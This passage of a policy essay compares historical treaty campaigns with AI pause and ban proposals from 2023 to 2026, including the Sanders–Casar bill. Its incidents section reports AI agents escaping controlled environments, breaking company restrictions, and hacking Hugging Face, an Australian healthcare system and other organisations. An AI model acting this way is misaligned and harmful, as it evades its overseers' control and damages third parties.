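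The moratorium's collapse was a second setback, but the negotiators had learned that the obstacle was verifying a ban on underground tests. Scientists could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but they could confuse small underground ones with earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union regarded more than two or three visits a year as spying. Eisenhower had offered in 1959 to ban only atmospheric tests as a first step, and in August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a full draft treaty that exempted underground tests.

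The Cuban missile crisis came two months later. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed on a treaty in under two weeks, using the 1962 draft as their starting point. The Senate approved it 80 to 19. This is what Kingdon's account would predict, since a crisis made leaders willing to act and specialists already had a text.

Historians disagree about how much the campaigners mattered. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives them much of the credit. He can point to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, who carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped organize public support for ratification. Marc Trachtenberg instead sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement between the superpowers, in which West Germany's lack of nuclear weapons was central. Both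 accounts could be partly true, because a campaign can build public support for an agreement that leaders want for other reasons.

But once the partial test ban had reduced fallout, most people lost interest in testing, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Leicht fears that politicians will pass the easy half of an AI treaty and call it a victory, and the partial test ban is a reasonable precedent for that fear. Still, no one had a realistic chance of getting a complete ban in 1963, and the partial one did greatly reduce fallout.

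### The Senate's vote of 1999

Governments adopted a comprehensive test ban in 1996, 42 years after Nehru's call. India, which by then wanted to keep its nuclear options open, blocked the text in a Geneva forum that worked by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several still have not, so moving it to the General Assembly got it adopted but did not make it binding.

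President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. In September 1999, Democratic senators demanded a vote and threatened to hold up other business. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, who knew how his members would vote, offered them a vote within about two weeks. They accepted before realizing they were far short of the 67 votes they needed. Clinton and 62 senators from both parties asked for a delay, but a handful of Republicans blocked it. On 13 October, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

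The US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 looks like a clear example of advocates asking too soon. The United States has not ratified the treaty since, and no president has asked for another vote. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but his officials did not want to lose again and said they would wait until they had the votes. The defeat also gave other governments an excuse. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said it was matching the United States.

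The harm is harder to attribute to the vote itself, because the treaty was already stuck in a committee whose chairman opposed it. The Law of the Sea convention, which Kelley and Pevehouse use as an example, has never lost a vote in the full Senate, yet the United States has not ratified it either. Obama perhaps had enough influence with Republican senators for one arms control treaty, and he used it on a new agreement with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which passed in 2010 with 71 votes. Even without the 1999 vote, the test ban might well have waited behind that agreement.

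The vote probably made a second attempt riskier, because dozens of senators had gone on record against the treaty. But the treaty's supporters kept what they had already gained. The United States remained a signatory, helped pay for the international network that detects explosions, and conducted no nuclear tests in the following quarter-century.

For AI, the lesson of this case is that forcing a formal decision is riskier than making a proposal. Stevenson's 1956 speech did not require anyone to vote on a treaty, so Eisenhower could adopt a similar policy two years later without explaining a change of vote. Senators who voted no in 1999 could not change position as easily. A sponsor of an AI treaty who wants a recorded vote to expose opponents should expect it to make those opponents somewhat harder to win over later.

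### Autonomous weapons since 2013

The campaign closest to AI concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and called for a ban before armies had deployed such weapons widely. The next year, states began discussing the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons.

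This quick start was misleading. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. They set up a group of experts that met from 2017, agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, and failed in 2021 to agree on negotiating a treaty. The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and this may affect his reporting.

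In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons were wrong to model their strategy on earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. A landmine is a particular object that a treaty can describe and ban, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to a drone, a ship or a missile battery. Governments already use some weapons, such as missile defences, that fire without a human decision each time. Autonomy also promises much larger military advantages than landmines, which many generals thought they could do without.

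Rosert and Sauer had already criticized the campaign's main argument in 2019. Campaigners said that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, as the laws of war require, but engineers may make machines that can, and then the argument fails. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Their criticism is useful to AI treaty drafters because advanced AI also has no fixed physical form. MIRI's draft tries to solve that problem by limiting computing power, which inspectors can count, though we have seen that such a limit quickly loses its effect.

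The campaign did change what governments would say. In 2013 Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that by November 2026 around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, as did the UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross. Supporters had also taken the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In late October 2026, one of its committees voted for negotiations by 163 to five, with nine abstentions.

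Løvold reports that the five were Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. That resolution was milder and mainly asked for a report, so part of the US reversal is due to the different text, and the rest is probably due to the change of president. After 13 years of campaigning, the number of supporters had grown, but the most important opponents had not changed position or had become more opposed.

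### The review conference of November 2026

The 2026 talks began well. In September all 128 members agreed on a non-binding text that might lead to rules (The News International, *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 to turn the text into a protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, the diplomat who would chair that part of the conference, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

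The members met in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows how the proposal shrank in closed sessions:

| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
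| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority repeatedly made concessions to keep them and the Americans in the talks, and by the end the text contained neither the word "negotiate" nor any mention of prohibitions.

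Opinions differ on how bad this was. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and can recommend that it become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had given no clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, complains that states have agreed only to keep talking, for the fourteenth year. The word "elaborate" matters less than Løvold suggests, because diplomats who want a protocol can still write one in those two years, although Russia can refuse it in 2028 as easily as it refused this one.

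We can't know what would have happened without the campaign. Perhaps nobody would be discussing autonomous weapons at all, or a narrower effort, such as one to ban those that target people, might have got further. The campaign does not seem to have provoked the main opponents, who want these weapons for military reasons and would have opposed limits whoever proposed them. Delay has been a bigger problem, because armies have begun to use the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban in advance, and the longer they use them, the more they would have to give up.

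Supporters could now leave the CCW and write a treaty through the General Assembly or at a conference of their own. Governments used the General Assembly for the comprehensive test ban and for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, whose American supporters were easily swayed in the survey experiment by Herzog and colleagues. Such a treaty could exist within a year or two, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out of it.

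### Landmines, Kyoto and the states that stayed out

Treaty advocates cite the landmine campaign more often than any other precedent. Six organizations began it in 1992. In 1996, a CCW review conference produced only weak limits on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited any willing government to return to Ottawa the following year and sign a complete ban, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The earlier failure helped, because frustration with the CCW's consensus rule had brought together the governments and campaigners who wrote the new text.

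The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It was still worth having, because it led many countries to destroy their stocks and made it harder for anyone to sell mines. Each member that gives up landmines protects some civilians whatever other countries do. That is much less true of a limit on advanced AI, because a few countries hold most of the capability and a single holdout could build the system the others had renounced. In 2025 five European members that feel threatened by Russia, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave the treaty, which suggests that even a successful ban is weaker when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it.

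In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a climate agreement that set commitments for rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway, with commitments only for rich countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

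The protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States and did little to reduce global emissions, but it left behind rules for measuring them and some experience with emissions trading. The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely met the objections in the Senate's resolution. Every country, rich or poor, would make a pledge, but none would be legally bound to meet it, so Obama could join without the Senate's approval. His successors could also leave without it, and Trump has done so twice. Advocates of the early treaty can argue that Kyoto taught governments what would work, while critics can argue that governments lost 18 years because they ignored what the Senate had told them at the start.

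| Proposal | First prominent call | Later agreement | Years | What carried over | Did the states that refused join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | 1946 | Atomic energy agency, 1957 | 11 | Little directly; the idea of an agency supplying nuclear material | Yes, in a much weaker arrangement |
| End to nuclear tests | 1954 | Partial ban, 1963 | 9 | The 1962 draft, knowledge of how to detect tests, public support | Yes |
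| | | Comprehensive ban, 1996, not in force | 42 | The same, and a detection network | Signed by all the early testers; not ratified by the US |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | 2013 | None | 13 so far | A non-binding text and a large majority | No |
| Ban on landmines | 1992 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | 5 | A coalition of willing governments | No |
| Limits on greenhouse gases | 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 | Rules for measuring emissions | No |
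| | | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 27 | The same, and a looser design | The US joined, then left twice |

The first call for climate limits in the table is from a 1988 conference in Toronto, which urged countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth. The last column matters most for AI. The landmine campaign was fast because it proceeded without the states that refused. The powers that had refused did join the atomic agency and the partial test ban, but each of those agreements required much less of them than the original proposal would have. No powerful government in these cases accepted roughly the same treaty within a few years of turning it down.

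### Campaigns nobody remembers

The table covers these five proposals because people write about them. They usually do so because a treaty followed or the subject was nuclear war, so this selection distorts the lesson.

Studying only the treaties that succeeded can make early failure look like a normal step towards success, even if it did not help. Suppose states might have made treaties on 100 issues. On 60 of them somebody proposed one too early and failed, and on the other 40 nobody did. If 12 treaties eventually follow in the first group and 8 in the second, the success rate is 20 per cent in both, and the early proposals made no difference. But a historian who studies only the 20 treaties will find that 12 of them, or 60 per cent, began with a rejected proposal.

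The historian could even conclude the opposite of the truth. If early proposals halved the chance of a treaty, the first group would produce only 6. The historian would have 14 treaties, and 6 of them would still have a stirring story about a campaigner who was ignored at first. The 6 treaties that early proposals had prevented would be missing from the historian's list.

Some failed treaty proposals have been largely forgotten. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the closest parallel to the early plans for atomic energy is the interwar attempt to put aviation under international control. In 1932 France proposed giving the League of Nations control of heavy bombers. The disarmament conference broke down, and a decade later air forces were burning cities. At the 1992 Rio summit, some governments wanted a forest convention alongside those on climate and biodiversity. They settled for non-binding principles,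 and there is still no forest convention. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has studied forests as one of several problems on which states failed to create a treaty, a type of case that his field had mostly ignored.

Many causes fail before any government has the chance to refuse them. For *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter talked with people at the organizations that dominate humanitarian and human rights campaigning to learn why campaigners take up some problems and not others. She found that they judged a new cause partly on its merits and partly by who was promoting it, how it fitted with their existing work, and whether other respected groups had adopted it. A cause that these few well-connected organizations decline seldom gets any further.

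Autonomous weapons were once among her neglected causes. A small group of academics called for limits on them in 2009, but the large disarmament organizations showed little interest for several years. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and the international campaign began within months. If it had declined, the academics' proposal would probably be as obscure now as the French plan for bombers and would be left out of tables of past proposals.

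Carpenter's work also shows how arbitrary the starting dates are. Counting from 2009 instead of 2013 adds four years to the autonomous weapons campaign. The landmine campaign took five years from 1992, but governments had discussed restrictions on mines in the 1970s and put weak ones into the CCW in 1980. Dating the campaign from then would make it one of the slower cases rather than the fastest. People usually date a successful campaign from the founding of the organization that won, and overlook the earlier efforts that failed.

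AI has already passed the first of these filters, since Nobel laureates, company heads and a UN secretary-general have all called for international action. Most treaty proposals never get a hearing, so an AI treaty has a better chance than average. It is unclear how much better, because the attention has also alerted its opponents.

Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing their cases before they know the outcomes. Kelley and Pevehouse did this for a later stage, following treaties from signature whether or not they succeeded. Nobody keeps a register of treaties that were only proposed. The closest substitute may be the UN's record of draft resolutions, which a researcher could use to list every call for a new treaty in, say, the 1970s and trace what happened to each. The list would miss campaigns that no government sponsored, which are the ones Carpenter studies.

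## What followed the AI pause and treaty proposals of 2023 to 2026

Diplomats took five years to ban landmines and 27 to reach the Paris Agreement. Less than four years have passed since the first well-known proposal to limit AI, so it is too early to call these efforts failures. But we can already compare what advocates asked for with what governments and companies did next.

| Date | Proposal | Main request | Position in early December 2026 |
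|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No company halted |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Some senior officials have quoted it |
| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | No agreement |
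| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No government has adopted one |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' letter | Tools that would let the US government slow AI | Congress has not provided them |
| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised the evaluators |
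| 23–24 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban, a pause and international agreements | In committee in both chambers |

### Officials who cited the 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. No company stopped training, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month. The signatories also wanted governments to track large computing clusters, support outside audits and develop watermarks for AI output, and these requests had more success. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report large clusters and training runs, and told officials to write guidance on watermarking. Specialists were discussing these ideas before the letter, so the overlap is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order.

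Officials' references to the letters are better evidence. In April 2023, Reuters reported that 12 members of the European Parliament, all working on the EU's AI Act, had responded to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns. They asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on AI. They also promised to add rules for powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal had lacked. That September, von der Leyen read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament and proposed a global panel of scientists to advise governments on AI.

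The UN set up such a panel in 2025. Its supporters had other reasons for wanting one, including the example of the UN's climate panel, so the statement was at most one cause among several. Still, people who were writing laws used the two letters to justify milder measures than the signatories wanted.

### Two calls in a quiet year

The proposals of autumn 2025 were bolder. More than 200 prominent people signed the red-lines call, which set governments a deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed the superintelligence statement. Two days after the red-lines call, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI. He told the Council almost the same thing in September 2026.

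No government took up either demand over the following nine months. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He announced his bill more than ten months after the statement.

Advocates got a quicker response in 2023, when they asked for less, than in 2025, when they had more experience and equally famous supporters. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just startled many people in 2023, while nothing comparable had happened in autumn 2025. This fits Kingdon's idea that proposals have to wait for a policy window, although two episodes are very little evidence.

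### Incidents and the language of pacing

In July 2026 officials had new AI incidents to respond to. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents getting onto the internet, exchanging tens of thousands of messages and cooperating to break the company's restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their systems had hacked into other organisations.

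The AI employees published *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. Amodei used nearly the same title for his essay in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". On 22 September António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech to world leaders (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Within about two months, the employees' own chief executives and the head of the UN were using their language. This is the clearest sign of influence in the 2026 record, though the employees asked only for the ability to slow down, and calling for "pacing" commits a speaker to much less than calling for a "pause".

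Company leaders went further on 30 November, when Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve its successors. Phillips adds that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Two months earlier Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had asked every country to halt AI that improves itself. He and Amodei still disagree about the remedy, but both now want governments to control this kind of AI.

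Anthropic's delay is about a quarter as long as the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023. It applies only to Anthropic, so it did not restrain Amazon. Phillips reports that on 1 December Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, a large Amazon model that anyone can download and modify.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but changed its central definition before introducing it. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the first version covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the later version covers AI that exceeds human performance across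 most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The revision was sensible because an opponent could have argued that the first version banned products already on sale.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release any not already released, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, The Standard reports. A president who disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty.

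The short international clause would make it US policy to seek agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on those agreements. Neither the official summaries nor the press reports mention a deadline or a list of countries that must join, and Congress cannot easily force an unwilling president to negotiate. In an interview shown in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared the agreements he wants to those of the Cold War.

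The domestic pause would start without waiting for any of these agreements. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to this. Leicht most fears this arrangement, in which Americans stop and others continue. Sanders asked Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits, including a ban, but his bill does not depend on their success.

The wording of Sanders's bill seems to owe more to ordinary regulation than to earlier pause and treaty proposals. It measures training in "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that also appears in Biden's order and in SB 1047. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the limit in both of those, and the same as the one in the EU's AI Act. The MIRI draft treaty has a limit of 10^24, so Sanders's drafters did not copy it. The superintelligence statement of 2025 would have allowed governments to lift the ban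 one day, but the bill would not.

The campaigners behind the earlier letters were clearly working alongside Sanders. ControlAI advised on the bill, and on 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its projects. He had already announced the bill by then, so the speech cannot have prompted it.

Others took milder positions almost at once. On 3 September a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. The bill is not a good example of the radical flank effect, because its sponsors must have drafted it before they saw Sanders's bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI is a better example. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but declined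 to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. He also wants Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" the day Sanders announced the bill (ITIF, 2026). It cited medical progress, productivity and lower costs for families, reasons it could have given against almost any strict AI law.

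### What governments and companies agreed

Governments and companies produced more joint texts on AI risk between September and November 2026 than in the previous two years. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Date in 2026 | Text or meeting | Who took part | What they agreed or discussed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Carolina Principles | All G20 members | Avoid creating new AI regulators | Leaders' formal adoption in December |
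| 21 September | Call for control of frontier AI models | 22 states at first | Keep AI under human control | How to enforce this |
| 25 September | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | United States and China | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six technology chiefs | Internal controls and outside auditors | Any legal penalty |
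| 9 November | Paris Call | Governments and seven companies at first | Disclose known risks and be able to interrupt models | Timetable and sanctions |
| November | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | United States and China | Keep humans involved in major military operations | What "major" means |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | About 150 expected participants | A framework for managing AI risk | The framework's text |

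The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place legal duties on developers, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights binds the states that ratify it. None of these limits how capable an AI system may become. Governments began work on the treaty before the pause letter.

The White House accord, which Silva (2026) describes in *Superintelligence Accord* as a one-page voluntary pledge, offers the weakest limits of the texts. Companies can change such pledges. Sanders's office quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay models if its safeguards fell behind, and criticises the industry for doing little to honour such commitments. Semafor reported that Anthropic relaxed that policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

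The accord and the summit also share an odd term for AI. Trump wants officials to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House says China accepted the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Campaigners had spent years using the word to warn of a particular danger. If Trump's use catches on, a ban on superintelligence will sound to many Americans like a ban on all AI, and treaty drafters may need another name for what they want to prohibit.

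The two understandings with China are small but concern real dangers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said of the November understanding that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a person. The second version is much narrower, because many military decisions don't involve starting a major operation. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two governments have widened an existing understanding. They were still competing as hard as before, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips.

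The Paris Call has moved closest to what safety advocates ask of companies. Developers that sign it promise evaluations that cover loss of human control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results, Libnanews (2026) reports. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign. AI safety has regained some ground in Paris since February 2025, when Vice President Vance said there that he would not talk about it.

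At Bridgetown, Guterres asked for an international framework with "credible, independent oversight mechanisms", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework beforehand as a structure to help countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation, as Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Gill worried most about capacity, since rich countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and the poorest have six.

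Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for a framework within a year. The red-lines campaigners wanted an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, so even if Guterres gets everything he asked for, governments will have something weaker almost a year after that deadline. His term ends on 31 December, and his successor will have to decide whether to spend much of a new secretary-general's influence on the framework.

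### Has support grown?

Polls on a pause are hard to compare. In April 2023 YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities, using different wording and methods that month, found 51 per cent. Comparing one firm's 2023 poll with another's 2026 poll could therefore show a change of 18 points even if opinion had not moved.

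In Pew Research Center surveys that used the same wording each time, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. The jump coincided with ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4 and both of the 2023 letters, so it is impossible to tell from the surveys which of them caused it. The share did not rise over the next two years, although campaigning continued. Concern is also a poor measure of support for a treaty, since a person can worry about AI and still want America to win a race with China.

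The Sentience Institute, another research group, asked Americans in 2021 and 2023, in the same words, whether they supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Support rose from about 58 per cent to 69 per cent. The question is about machines that can feel, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so the rise cannot be credited to the letters either.

The clearest change among politicians is that more of them talk about AI. At the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised it in 2026, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The 135 presumably include Trump, who used his speech to reject global control of AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, counted 40 US lawmakers, about 7 per cent of Congress, who were discussing loss of control over AI by mid-2026. Those lawmakers would not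 necessarily vote for a ban.

Signatures on an unchanged text measure support more directly. The call that Norway and Finland launched with 22 states had 32 and the European Commission by 20 November, according to Head Topics. By the same date, the Paris Call had 17 states, and the number of developers backing it had risen from seven to ten since Macron announced it. These governments were probably easier to persuade than the two that matter most, but they joined within two months and nobody paid them to.

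Bill sponsorship shows much less progress. In September 2025 senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would fine companies at least $1 million a day for violations. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, listed cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, by June 2026. The bill therefore had at most four cosponsors after almost nine months, though it was much milder than Sanders's. That count predates the July attack. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so every sponsor of an AI bill will have to sign on again in January. Researchers could then compare the sponsors of the same proposal before and after a year of incidents.

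### Letters, incidents and elections as causes

Officials who explain why they are acting usually cite the incidents. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because agents had escaped controlled environments. The UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, and the Council very likely invited him because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company.

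Sanders's press release of 3 September follows the same pattern. It lists the agent incidents, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and the companies' promises to stop if they lost control, but does not mention the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. In his Senate speech on 2 December, he cited recent failures in air travel and banking, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain, and an OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

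But Sanders also told the Senate to listen to experts, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Amodei and Musk. Each of them had signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both. He doesn't need to cite a three-year-old document if he can quote the people who signed it. The most lasting effect of the 2023 letters may have been to make these four men the recognised authorities on the danger, although Hinton and Musk were already famous.

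The incidents explain why politicians acted in September better than they explain what Sanders proposed. Agents that break out of a test environment and hack a company are a reason for stricter security tests, and the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act responded with guidelines for using agents. A permanent ban on superintelligence is a much less obvious response. Campaigners had been asking for such a ban for almost a year, and one of their organisations helped Sanders with the bill. Without them, he might well have written something closer to the House bill or returned to his moratorium on data centres.

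Better AI would have increased the pressure on governments even without accidents. In June, before the Hugging Face attack and July's other incidents, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share their models with the government before release, ExecutiveGov reports. Nothing suggests that open letters prompted the order. The more plausible cause is officials' fear of what the newest models could do.

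Warnings from company leaders are harder to separate from the campaign, because some of them signed the early statements and have employees who signed the later ones. Their commitment also varies with the audience. On 2 September, Altman supported the administration's call for light regulation at the G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Ten days later he agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Sanders's office quotes the companies' admissions because they are good evidence against them, and TechRadar suggests the companies' willingness to consider slowing down gives his proposal credibility.

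The midterms probably affected the timing too. When Sanders unveiled his text, he said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). Possible presidential candidates were already releasing AI plans, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had released his the day before (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). They were responding to voters' worries, often about jobs and electricity prices.

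Since the election, Sanders has told the Senate that voters in 46 of 47 communities chose to stop or limit data centres. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes counts roughly 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Those votes were about local costs and land use.

### Washington's position

The American government has done more about AI risk since the summer but has not changed its position on international limits. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the two unveiled their bill the day after Trump told the UN that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Kratsios's two speeches to the Security Council, a year apart, suggest that the proposals of 2025 and 2026 neither softened the government's position nor hardened it much. The government had already rejected global control before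 most of the events in this section.

Washington has also tried to persuade other governments. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official says the US would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Every member agreed the next day, including China and Russia. The Carolina Principles ask governments to regulate AI within each existing sector and to count the cost of delaying new products. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in December, when Trump hosts them at his golf club in Doral, near Miami.

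Several governments thus supported two different approaches within weeks. France endorsed principles against new regulators in September, then organised the Paris Call in November. Britain also endorsed the principles before joining the call, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. Countries that sign non-binding texts this easily have not decided much, and a later American president could probably persuade most of them to support a different text.

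Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the pause, the regulation and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports. Democrats will control both chambers, so Sanders's bill could get the hearings that a Republican Congress never gave it. The bill will almost certainly not become law before 2029, because Trump can veto it and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds of the Senate needed to override him. His Executive Order 14409 already rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

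Another Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, has made a proposal that fits more easily with the administration's own talks. In September Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. The incident channel involves no inspections, and neither government has said it would accept them.
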